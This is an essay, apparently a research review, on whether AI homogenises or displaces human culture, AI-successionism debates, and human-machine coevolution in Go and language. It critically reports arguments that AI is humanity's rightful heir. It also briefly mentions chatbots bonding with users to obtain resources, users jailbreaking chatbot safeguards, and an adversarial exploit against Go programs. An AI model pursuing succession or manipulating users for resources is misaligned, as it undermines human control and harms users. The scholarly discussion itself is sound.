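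The studies in which variety grew show that AI doesn't have to make culture more uniform. They are less reliable for predicting what most people will do, because careful exploration takes effort and AI gives a passable first answer in seconds. Another study that Lai and colleagues cite followed 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that their habits were very persistent. But many of the experiments that found a loss of variety lasted a single short session, which gave participants no time to get bored with the machine's output.

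### A blander culture and a displaced one

Homogenisation makes a culture blander but doesn't necessarily reduce human influence over it. People composed the original elevator music, and people took the lighthouse photographs that image generators learned from. A thousand forums of agents might each develop a distinct style that no person had chosen or could change, and the resulting culture would be outside human influence without being bland.

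Blandness could still contribute to displacement, because listeners can't steer music very far by choosing among songs that are nearly the same. It could also slow displacement, because human musicians would stand out more easily among machine-made songs that all sounded alike.

According to the dependence argument, if machine culture loses variety without new human material, it still needs people, which gives them some protection. But it might not need many of them. In the song-tempo example, ten human songs in every hundred were enough to preserve most of the variance, and on Moltbook a minority of agents stayed highly novel while most of the others narrowed. Companies could perhaps keep machine culture varied by paying a few thousand inventive people, while nothing anyone else wrote or sang affected it.

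Even those few might become unnecessary where machines can test new variants themselves. They can already do this for some software and mathematics, where a program can check whether the code runs or the proof holds. For songs and stories, the closest thing to a test is still finding out whether people like them.

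## Whether displacement would be a loss

If machines came to make, spread and select nearly all culture, and people could no longer influence where it went, most people would probably consider this a loss. Some AI researchers would not, because they see advanced machines as humanity's descendants. Others think machines could matter morally in their own right, so a decline in human influence might be good overall even if it was bad for humans.

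Much of this debate is about whether machines should replace humans altogether, which goes further than displacing human culture, since people could live comfortably for centuries in a culture they no longer influenced. But anyone content for machines to replace humanity would presumably be content for them to replace its culture too, and many of the reasons on both sides apply to either case.

### Mind children and worthy successors

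In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people by future machines because he considers them "mind children", or "ourselves in more potent form". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, which is hostile to this view, describes the history behind it as a four-billion-year arms race among genes that finally backfired on them by producing a species that could build its own replacement.

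Comparing machines to children is attractive because parents usually hope their children will outlive them. But parents don't usually expect their children to replace everyone else's. If a few companies build the machines, most people will be closer to the position of the other families, whose children are replaced.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gives a more explicit argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons:

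1. No government or consensus decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented. The first and last of the four steps in his argument seem the weakest. Countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without a world government. Among people, intelligence doesn't reliably bring power, although a much larger difference in intelligence might. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly.

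He has separate reasons for welcoming it. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects designers to understand the minds they build and improve them deliberately. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. In *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. Current systems don't fit his description well, because developers can't fully explain how large models reach their answers.

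Sutton also thinks people can choose whether to see machines as their offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship would not reassure him, because the Nazis were human too and people would rightly worry about handing power to a generation of them. This is a strong reply, because whether succession is good depends on what the successors do, whatever we call them. When Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach machines, Patel said he didn't think so, but that parents still manage to teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

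For Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, whether displacement would be a loss depends on whether the successor is worthy. His interview series, which includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, explores what kinds of intelligence would deserve to steer the future after humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, where he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If machines could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let them? *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that he opposes human torment and destruction but remains open to replacement.

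The image of passing a torch gives no reason to get rid of humans, because a flame can light a second torch without going out on the first. An argument for getting rid of them would need a further claim, such as that machines would turn the resources humans use into more or better experience. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction, but that a successor might preserve some of this value if extinction happened anyway.

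### The impartial case for accepting decline

A reader of Kulveit and colleagues' paper *Gradual Disempowerment* made a milder argument in an online discussion. The industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy as a class, but few people now regret it, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and most other people gained. The reader argued that a peaceful decline in human influence could be good for similar reasons, if machines turn out to have interests that count morally. Humans could trade with machines that had different goals, and from an impartial point of view, it seems arbitrary to count minds made of cells but not minds made of silicon.

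Another participant asked what humans would have left to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Like Davidson, the reader answered that people would still own property, and added that the law already protects individuals who are far weaker than the rest of society combined. The participant doubted that chimpanzees or dolphins could ever have bound humans by law, and said that machines would end up owning all the capital if they invested it better.

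Humans could lose their majority share of capital without becoming poorer. Suppose that humans own 90% of all capital and earn 3% a year on it, machines own 10% and earn 6%, and everyone reinvests everything. Machines would own more than half after about 77 years, but humans would by then be almost ten times as rich as at the start. However, their shrinking share would still hurt them in competition for things in fixed supply, such as land.

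The comparison with aristocrats has two other weaknesses. Aristocrats kept their property only where the new rulers respected it, and the Bolsheviks did not. Also, nobody doubted that the commoners who gained from industry had feelings, but it is unclear whether machines do.

*Eigenism* (2026) describes a more extreme version of the impartial argument. Human lives take a lot of resources to sustain and are prone to suffering. If the same resources could support many more digital minds living contented lives, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, would apparently have to favour replacing humanity. This could happen without violence if people stood by while economic forces eroded their influence.

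### Experience and consent

The utilitarian case depends on machines being able to feel, because machines that felt nothing could not enjoy their culture. Some moral theories count preferences instead of feelings, but it's disputed whether a system that pursues goals without feeling anything has preferences that matter. There is no accepted test for machine experience. A chatbot's claim to be conscious is poor evidence, since it learned to write from conscious people and its developers can train it to claim or deny consciousness. Still, even Kulveit, who rejects succession, thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AI could matter morally.

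Handing the future to machines that experience nothing could be terrible, and so could mistreating billions of machines that do have experiences. Sutton emphasises the second danger, and has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* But people could avoid both mistakes by treating machines well while keeping their own influence.

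Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people could not refuse something inevitable. Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so succession would mainly have to happen by force or trickery. He cites no survey, but he is probably right about what most people want. They might change their minds, but their agreement would mean little if machines had talked them into it.

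Future generations can't consent to the culture we leave them, whether it is machine or human. Requiring consent therefore strongly protects people alive now but is less useful for deciding what their great-grandchildren should inherit.

### Keeping something because it exists

Someone could accept that machine culture would be better than human culture and still not want it to take over. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen defended a general bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a Marxist, and his conservatism had little to do with party politics. He thought that a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated it as a mere container for beauty. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies two further grounds in his work for keeping things.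 A thing can have special value for people because of their relationship to it, and people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping them.

Cohen's argument works even if machines have experiences and make better music than people do. But the bias is not absolute, and a large enough improvement might outweigh it. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a passage in which Cohen declined to say how much weight the bias should have. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, adds that people who want to maximise value can explain many cases of this bias by counting a thing's history as part of its value. An old ballad could then be worth more than an equally beautiful new one because generations had sung it.

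Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises harder cases. A sandcastle can be beautiful without anyone having reason to preserve it for ever. Or suppose scholars found a fake of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could get the original by destroying the fake. Nebel thinks they would have reason to make the exchange, but Cohen's principle favours keeping the fake because it is the book that exists.

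The same problem would arise after displacement. If machine culture had already replaced human culture and had some value of its own, Cohen's principle would give people a reason to keep it and no reason to bring human culture back. Nebel prefers a conservatism based on concern for valuable things that can fare well or badly. People can, but it's less clear whether a culture can, apart from the people who live in it.

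Cohen's principle also can't sensibly protect every cultural variant, because people drop words and tunes all the time. If human culture were merely marginalised, its existing works could all survive in libraries. The principle therefore counts mainly against displacement that ends living practices, such as singing together.

### Taking part in a tradition

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that being attached to something gives people a reason to preserve it. As Nebel explains the view, nobody can be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet, so people today have a special reason to protect the culture they have. But people who grew up with machine-made songs might be attached to those songs, and would then have the same kind of reason to protect them.

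Scheffler's work on tradition offers a reason that is harder to transfer to machines. In an essay excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Scheffler*, he lists twelve considerations in favour of following a tradition. Some concern useful things that traditions supply, such as shared conventions and the wisdom of experience, and others concern a person's place in time. People cannot return to a moment as they can to a house, but a woman who keeps a yearly festival does what others did before she was born and will do after she dies. She joins what Scheffler calls a "custodial chain" of people who inherit something they value and pass it on.

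A machine might give better advice than a tradition does, but it can't take part in the tradition on someone's behalf. A father who wants to sing his daughter the lullaby his grandmother sang to him gains nothing from a machine that sings it better.

Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, argues that Scheffler's reasons explain why people do value traditions without showing that it is rational to value them for their own sake. Some of the benefits of tradition, such as making decisions easier, look like means to something else. If so, a newer practice, even one learned from a chatbot, might eventually provide them as well as the tradition did. People could still lose something important in the meantime, because a benefit that comes only from taking part in a tradition disappears when they stop, whatever the ultimate reason for valuing that benefit.

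This argument applies much more strongly to human practice than to human influence. A village could keep its festival while machines made everything else. It would still need children who wanted to continue the festival, and chess suggests that people can stay keen on an activity long after machines surpass them at it.

### Variety

A person with no attachment to Gaelic may still think the world would be poorer without it. *Eigenism* turns this concern into a reply to the utilitarian case for replacement. It gives individuals the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to a community. It measures that contribution with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages the difference each member makes over every order in which the members could join the group.

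Suppose a community cares only about how many different songs it can sing. One person knows a song that nobody else knows, and nine copies of a program all know a second song. The person's Shapley value is 1. Each copy's value is 1/9, because only the first copy to join adds a song, and each is equally likely to be first. A million more copies would leave the total at two songs. *Eigenism* also requires wellbeing to be connected to the community, so it gives little weight to large numbers of identical, isolated machines.

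The formula is less appealing when applied to people. Nine people who all knew the same song would also be worth 1/9 each, and most of us would deny that someone matters less because others resemble them. The formula would also not protect humans from machines more varied than they are.

Preserving variety also doesn't require human culture to stay dominant. A small human minority that kept its languages and crafts alive could preserve much of what makes human culture distinctive, even if machines made everything else.

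### Steering one's own life

People also have an interest in directing their own lives, which depends partly on the laws, beliefs and schools around them. They have this interest even if they aren't especially good at it. A town may reasonably want to elect its own mayor even if a computer would pick a better one.

Sutton doubts that most people have much influence to lose. He points out that they have no say over who controls atomic bombs and little control over their own governments. He would rather people work on local goals, such as caring for their families, because trying to control the whole future leads to conflict.

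He is right about individuals, but less so about people as a whole. One voter in ten million has almost no effect on an election, but the ten million together decide it. They would lose that collective influence if machines decided instead. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly argues that humanity has largely set its own goals throughout history, even though many people believed those goals came from God.

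People can hand over decisions without losing control. Patients, for example, rely on doctors but can usually change them. Likewise, people might let machines run much of their culture and still steer it, provided they could take the decisions back. If machines have interests, they may also have an interest in steering their own lives. People's interest in steering theirs therefore supports a lasting share of influence for them, but it doesn't show that they should control machines forever.

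### Two traditions that began with human songs

A guest at Faggella's symposium, a researcher at a major AI company, told Vox's reporter that he could accept human extinction. He said that AI systems had learned from human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

Because people pass on culture through learning, machines that learn from human texts could inherit some of it. But texts leave out many skills, such as judging by touch when dough is ready for the oven. They also contain conflicting values, so a model that learns from the writings of both slave owners and abolitionists could continue either tradition. It could also learn to describe kindness without acting kindly.

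Two machine traditions could begin with the same human ballads and develop for 500 years without human contribution. In the audible tradition, people can follow the songs. A child can learn one, and someone who studies them can explain why one verse is better than another. In the inaudible tradition, each song lasts a thousandth of a second and refers to millions of others. A person could study these songs for a lifetime and still be unable to tell a masterpiece from noise.

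Both traditions descend from human songs through an unbroken chain of learning, but descent alone doesn't seem enough to make them equally good continuations of human culture. The audible tradition has a better claim because people could still learn its songs, pass them on, and check whether they still presented cruelty as bad. But people might understand and love these songs, as readers love a foreign literature, without influencing what the machines sang next.

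The inaudible tradition differs from ordinary cultural change because at some point people can no longer take part in it, however much they study. Few English speakers today can read *Beowulf* in the original, but they can learn Old English. People also made every change between Old English and modern English, and each generation could talk to its parents and its children.

Machine culture might still be wonderful even if humans couldn't understand it. Dogs can't follow a string quartet, but that doesn't make the quartet any worse. An essay in Berfrois argues that whether we should assign moral worth to the future depends on whether we find it recognisable, because our judgements about good and bad become less certain as civilisations depart from ours. That seems to justify uncertainty about the worth of an unrecognisable future, but not the conclusion that it would be worthless.

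Vox objects to the idea of a cosmic standard of value, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves. Machines would also be valuable to themselves if they had interests. The inaudible songs could then be very good for the machines that enjoyed them, but people would still have lost a tradition their ancestors began. If no machine enjoyed anything, it's hard to see whom the songs would benefit.

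### Why belief in succession might spread

Kulveit thinks successionism, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir, could spread whether or not it is true. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that AI progress causes painful tensions and that people are drawn to ideas that relieve them. Someone who builds AI may know the arguments that it could end in disaster and still want to be one of the good guys. Other people grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism lets builders see themselves as heroes and lets others see their obsolescence as progress.

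He expects such an ideology to reuse familiar ideas, such as guilt about how humans treat animals and the comparison of prejudice against machines to racism. Chatbots might help it spread. Those that claim to be conscious and form bonds with users may persuade people to give them resources, although AI companies have reasons to train their models to behave differently.

Kulveit's evidence is mostly quotations, which show that people express these ideas but not why they believe them. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, and Vox did find employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium. But people who work on AI probably also spend more time on the arguments for succession, so they would probably be there even if the arguments alone had convinced them.

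A belief can spread because it is comforting and still be true. A doctor might recommend handwashing mainly because it makes her look careful, and handwashing would still prevent infections. The opposing belief, that humans are irreplaceable, could be explained the same way, since people who dread becoming obsolete have a motive to hold it. But Kulveit's account could weaken one reason for believing in succession. If the idea would spread equally well whether it was true or false, its acceptance by many clever people would not be evidence for it.

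Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he argues against it only in a short appendix. He accuses its supporters of defending a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be good, and then treating it as support for a much bolder one, that whatever succession happens by default will be good. He also thinks that people could become far wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand anything over, and that replacing humanity now might irreversibly destroy things nobody yet understands.

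This argument for waiting holds even if a better culture than ours is possible and machines can have experiences. Waiting would delay whatever good machine lives might contain, but it would leave the choice open. Even someone who accepts Faggella's image of the flame has reason to wait until we can tell whether a machine is carrying it.

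## What coevolution is, and whether humans and machines are coevolving

Humans and machines would both change even if people waited. Developers retrain models on what people write and prefer, and people pick up game moves, words and habits from the models. Many researchers call this coevolution. If they are right, people still have some influence over the machines that influence them, but close contact could leave people with very little influence if they are the only ones adjusting.

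### Change in both directions

Biologists who define coevolution usually cite a 1980 article by the ecologist Daniel Janzen. In Janzen's definition, quoted by Yoder (2025) in *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”*, a trait in one population changes in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population then evolves in response to that change.

*Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) gives the example of wasps that lay their eggs inside caterpillars. Caterpillars evolved an immune response that expels the eggs, and the wasps then evolved a venom that shuts that response down. Without the venom, the caterpillars would have adapted to the wasps, but the two would not have coevolved.

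Other definitions are looser or stricter than Janzen's. Brown University's *Coevolution* begins with a loose one, in which one species changes genetically in response to a genetic change in another, whether or not the other responds. Many biologists now use a stricter one, in which two specific species adapt to each other at the same time. Yoder points out that Janzen never required the changes to be simultaneous, and that researchers have rarely demonstrated the strict kind in the wild. Even for monarch butterflies and the poisonous milkweeds they eat, 16 years separated the study that measured selection on the plants' poisons from the one that measured selection on the butterflies' ability to cope with them.

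Janzen's definition fits humans and machines best, with cultural variants in place of genes. The loose definition would count a typist who learns to use a keyboard as coevolving with it. The strict one would exclude almost every case, because many companies and many groups of people influence one another at different times. Janzen also warned that two species may suit each other because their traits happened to match when they first met. For instance, small children learn to use touchscreens quickly, but children could point before touchscreens existed.

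Coevolution is easy to confuse with four other relationships:

| Relationship | What it means | Among living things | With technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | Each population changes in response to the other | Caterpillars evolve defences against wasp eggs, and wasps evolve a venom against the defences | Users find prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards, developers retrain it, and users find new prompts |
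| One-sided adaptation | One party adjusts and the other does not adjust in return | Harmless hoverflies evolve to look like wasps, while the wasps stay the same | Typists learn a keyboard layout that never changes |
| Domestication | One population controls which members of the other reproduce | Farmers breed maize with larger ears | Developers build on the model versions that customers like and drop the rest |
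| Mutualism | Both benefit | Leafcutter ants supply leaves to a fungus and eat the fungus | Drivers get better routes from a navigation app, which improves with their location data |
| Parasitism | One benefits at the other's expense | A tapeworm feeds inside a dog | A computer worm uses people's computers to copy itself |

Two species coevolve when each changes in response to the other, whether both benefit (mutualism) or one benefits at the other's expense (parasitism). A machine benefits in this sense when people or other machines run, copy and maintain it more, even if it feels nothing. The wasps are parasites that coevolve with their hosts. Leafcutter ants and their fungus are mutualists that coevolved, with the fungus becoming easier for the ants to eat. Domestication can also change the domesticator. In several populations that kept dairy animals, a gene variant that lets adults digest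 milk became common.

Evidence of coevolution would therefore not show that the relationship is good for people. A slot machine company could spend years adjusting its machines to its customers' habits, and the customers could change their habits in response while getting steadily poorer.

### How people change machines

Human influence on machines is easy to demonstrate, because developers seek it through training text, ratings and sales. Lo and Zhao describe this in evolutionary terms, treating a family of models as a lineage and each cycle of training and release as a generation. In these terms, human text supplies much of what a lineage inherits, while ratings and sales help determine which versions have successors.

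Janzen's definition requires only that a population's traits change in response to another's, however the change comes about. Machines can therefore count as responding to people even though their developers decide on the changes, just as maize grew larger ears without deciding to. The developers' role matters more for predicting what happens next, because developers can stop responding to people, as AlphaGo Zero's did when they left human games out of its training.

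Developers also respond to some people far more than others. A company can adjust a model to suit paying customers and a few thousand raters, while most of the people whose speech and work the model changes have no effect on the next version. For those people, adaptation is nearly one-sided.

### Seventy years of Go

The best evidence that machines have changed human culture comes from professional Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They studied only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

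The researchers graded every move with KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance the player gave up by not playing KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the move scores 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 patterns of play for each decision, or 58 billion in all.

They also looked for each game's novel move, the first move at which it departed from every earlier game in their records. Novel moves began to come earlier after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

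Novel moves, which depart from familiar sequences, also got better. Before 2016, they scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, so the gap shrank to about 0.09.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised what the programs did. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. So did moves well after the 20th, by which point 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices also improved. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, as if the programs had played them before AlphaGo's victory. If players were copying, this should have made many human moves look less novel, but the trend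 hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they are worse at distinguishing understanding from looser imitation. A player who has absorbed a program's general style may choose the program's second-ranked move, which would score well and still count as different from KataGo's choice.

A comparison of games before and after 2016 also can't show by itself that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps test this. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but a general improvement unrelated to AI would not easily explain the difference.

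In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) finds a smaller effect. From 118,348 games between humans played from 1600 to 2024, he concluded that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves. This finding is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results because Beheim measured strategy by the first two moves, and players can begin in a traditional way and still depart from tradition at the tenth move.

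Beheim also shows that Go could change abruptly without machines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a popular and reasonably successful eighth move, which vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Human play had also been drifting towards machine play before any strong program existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves over the last 300 years increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise after 2017. The programs may therefore have sped up some changes that people would eventually have made themselves.

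### Move 37, Move 78 and a taught exploit

Frisch and colleagues use Go to illustrate what they call synthetic counteradaptation, in which humans and AI take turns adapting to each other. They pick out three events:

1. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo played Move 37, which hardly any human would have considered.
2. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol took a risky approach and played Move 78, which was just as unexpected, and won.
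3. Later, researchers at FAR AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, trained a program to find weaknesses in Go programs that outperform humans. They taught one of its strategies to amateurs, who used it to beat programs of that standard.

The sequence shows that people can respond to superhuman machines, and that machines can help them do it. It falls short of coevolution because the events weren't a series of responses to one another. Move 78 was one player's response during a match, not a change in how a population played. The exploit was not a response to Move 78, and it worked against different programs. The sequence also includes no step where machines change because of what people did. If developers retrained their programs to resist the exploit, and players then changed their strategies again, the exchange would be much closer to Janzen's definition.

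A less dramatic sequence from the same game fits better. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and professionals then changed how they played in response to AlphaGo and its successors. This completes each of Janzen's two steps once, with cultural variants changing instead of genes.

The next round of coevolution in Go may not be reciprocal, because the strongest programs now learn without human games. Professionals still study these programs, but their own play does not affect how the next program plays unless a developer decides that it should. After one round of coevolution, humans now seem to be doing most of the adapting, and they have benefited, at least in the quality of their moves.

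### A strategy that outlasted the machines

Professional Go players are unusual because they study for years and have strong reasons to copy whatever wins. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* tested whether ordinary people would also keep a strategy a machine had found. Its 1,155 participants, recruited online in the United States and Britain, played a game in which each of ten moves along a network gained or lost points.

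The obvious approach was to avoid losses, which could earn at most 2,000 points. The better approach was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach links worth 400, which could earn:

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

Among the 600 participants in populations without machines, only one discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

In the 15 populations that started with some machine players, the machines had discovered it during training. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of the five might be machines but not which ones. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% chose a machine.

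The machines took part only in the first generation, but people in 9 of the 15 populations used the strategy in every later one. The other 6 lost it. Between 30% and 50% of the players in each later generation could describe the strategy in writing, so at least some of them understood it.

The researchers had to design the game carefully to get this result. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help but couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. So a machine's discovery must be something people would miss on their own but can learn. People must also be able to see that it works. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the highest scorer.

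That last condition is often not met outside games. A Go player knows who won, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a friendship may never find out whether different advice would have worked better. Some discoveries also fail the condition that people can learn them. The researchers give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins at superhuman levels. Biologists use its predictions, but it has not so far given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

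The experiment tested only the machines' influence on people. The machines trained before anyone saw their play and never learned from the participants, so the experiment shows how machine-made variants can enter human culture, but it does not show coevolution.

### Words that may come from chatbots

Language could provide a longer loop. Chatbots learned their word choices from text that people wrote, people read and repeat what chatbots write, and developers can train later models on the result. According to *Technohybridism*, researchers estimate that people used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, the models had also helped write roughly 14% of the text of United Nations press releases and up to 24% of the text of corporate ones.

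Those figures show machine text entering documents that carry people's names, but a person can submit a chatbot's sentence without learning anything from it. Speech is better evidence of learning. *Technohybridism* summarises a preprint by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in people's unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. In an experiment, they also found that brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them.

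These words may have become more common in speech for several reasons. They may already have been coming into fashion, and chatbots may favour them because they were becoming popular in the text the chatbots learned from. The speakers or their topics may have changed over the same years. Someone speaking without a script may be repeating phrases from notes that a chatbot helped to write, without having adopted the words themselves.

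The experiment deals with most of these problems, because the chatbot chose its words before the participants chose theirs. But people commonly borrow words from whoever they are talking to, and often drop them soon afterwards. A short experiment can't show that a borrowed word lasts for years or spreads to people who never use chatbots. The two findings support each other fairly well, since one shows a change over several years and the other a mechanism that could produce it. Neither shows how much of the change came from machines.

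If chatbots did cause much of the rise, English vocabulary would meet Janzen's definition, because models changed in response to human language and human language would then have changed in response to the models. Another round would follow when developers trained new models on transcripts and articles containing the borrowed words. This would happen unintentionally and be hard to detect, because a word doesn't show where the speaker picked it up.

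*Technohybridism* also describes studies of AI influence with larger stakes than a few favourite words. People who wrote with a language model that favoured one side of a debate changed their arguments, and afterwards reported attitudes closer to the model's side. In another study, AI suggestions moved the writing of participants in India towards Western styles. This second influence is especially lopsided, because models have learned less from some groups than from others, and then change how the less represented groups write.

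### Loops, mergers and lasting decline

Some sociologists make a broader claim, describing loops in which people's habits and algorithms shape each other. *Technohybridism* cites 2020 work of this kind by Fourcade and Johns. Recommender systems are the standard example. Suppose people play sea shanties on Fridays, so a music service starts to recommend them, and people then play even more.

The service and its listeners clearly influence each other, but the listeners themselves may not have changed. They may just be playing shanties because the service recommends them. To find out, the service could stop recommending shanties to a random group of listeners and check whether they still looked for them months later. If they did, their tastes or habits would have changed along with the ranking. Without such evidence, a feedback loop shows only that humans and machines interact, not that they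 coevolve.

A more radical possibility is that humans and AI combine. According to Lo and Zhao, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) consider whether the two could enter a new evolutionary relationship or undergo a major transition. In a major transition, organisms that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. For example, mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They now reproduce only inside cells, and the cells can't do without them.

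A major transition would require humans and machines to reproduce together, so that the success of one lineage was tied to the success of the other. Even heavy dependence on machines would not be enough. At present, people have children without copying any model, and companies copy one model for millions of unrelated customers. A family whose children inherited a personal AI system, which no other family could use and which lasted only as long as the family did, would be closer to the biological case. Nothing like that is common now, so a major transition is better understood as a possibility than as something already happening.

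*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics to study how relying on AI could affect human thinking over many years. The model tracks people's ability to reason about new problems, their accumulated knowledge, and the capability of machines. Machine capability changes quickly, while the two human quantities change slowly. Reasoning ability and knowledge each sustain themselves and support the other, and machines can strengthen or weaken these effects.

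Because machines change much faster than humans, the researchers simplify the model by assuming that machine capability has already adjusted to current human abilities, and they track only the two human quantities. With some settings, these settle at a stable positive level. If reasoning contributes less and less to knowledge, however, that stable level eventually disappears. Similarly, flattening one side of a shallow bowl a little barely moves a marble inside it, but flattening it slightly more lets the marble roll out. With other settings, human abilities rise and fall in a repeating cycle.

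The model shows how a small change in how people use AI could have a large and sudden effect, but it gives no evidence that we are near a point where this would happen. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a hypothesis and note that research on AI use has mostly measured short-term effects. Their simplification also requires machine capability to settle at a stable level if human abilities hold steady. Machines have kept improving for years while human abilities changed little, so the model may fit a later period, when progress in AI has slowed, better than the present.

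### Which human changes could keep pace

Lo and Zhao estimate that machines go through 25 to 120 generations for every human one. A machine generation is one cycle of training and release, which takes three months to a year, while a human generation takes 25 to 30 years. The estimate therefore ranges from 25 yearly cycles in 25 years to 120 three-month cycles in 30 years.

Human genes have no chance of keeping up. In the simplest model of selection on a gene variant, its share of the population, p, changes according to:

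dp/dt = s p (1 − p)

Here t is time in generations and s is the variant's advantage. If s is 0.05, the time the variant needs to go from 1% to 99% of the population is:

2 ln(99) / 0.05 ≈ 184 generations

An advantage of 5% is large for a gene, but the gene would still take roughly 4,600 to 5,500 years to become common. Machines would go through between 4,600 and 22,000 generations in that time. Whatever trait was useful when the gene began to spread would probably have stopped mattering long before the gene became common.

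The number of generations is only a rough guide to the speed of change, though, because machines can also evolve slowly. In three simulations by Lo and Zhao, selection typically took 600 to 2,200 machine generations to bring a population of AI systems close to the behaviour it favoured, or about 12 to 45 human generations if there are 50 machine generations to each human one. Those simulations relied on selection among existing types. Developers don't have to wait for that, because they can find a fault in a model and train the next version to avoid it.

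A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares three ways AI lineages could adapt. Under Darwinian evolution, better variants become more common only because they leave more copies. Under Lamarckian evolution, a lineage also passes on what it has learned. Under agent-directed evolution, it searches for improvements as well. Agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest, provided that learning is fast enough relative to natural selection.

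Human culture also passes on what people learn, which is why it can change much faster than human genes. The equation for genes can give a rough idea of the difference. If people reconsider a practice every month, and one version has a 5% advantage each time, the 184 steps take about 15 years instead of 5,000. Go players changed even faster. *Computers and chess masters* reports that most of their improvement came within two years of the first free program of this kind and then levelled off. The players had a clear measure of success, free access to the machine, and a profession that rewarded study.

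Where those conditions hold, adults can probably keep up with machines for a while by learning from each new version. They can pick up techniques, words and ways of checking a machine's work within months. Small organisations can also adapt quickly, as when a chess federation changes tournament rules. People without access to the machines will fall behind, as the Korean soldiers did.

Changes that depend on growing up are much slower. Younger Go players gained considerably more from AI than older ones, which suggests that part of any adjustment has to wait for new players to replace the old. A child will live through 18 to 72 generations of machines before turning 18. What schools teach children about today's machines will therefore be out of date by the time they grow up, unless it is general enough to apply to later ones. National laws and professional standards can also take years to agree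 on, and several new versions of the machines may be in use by then.

People could also narrow the gap by slowing down machine generations. Companies decide how often to release a new model, and a slower schedule would give people more time to respond to each one.

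## When evolving machines would go on benefiting humans

People could keep pace with machines and still be worse off. Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour the ones that benefit people. Butler hoped that machines would treat people kindly because they needed people. In Lo and Zhao's model, that need isn't enough unless people also give helpful machines more support than unhelpful ones, and machines can't easily replace that support.

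### Lineages, failures and repairs

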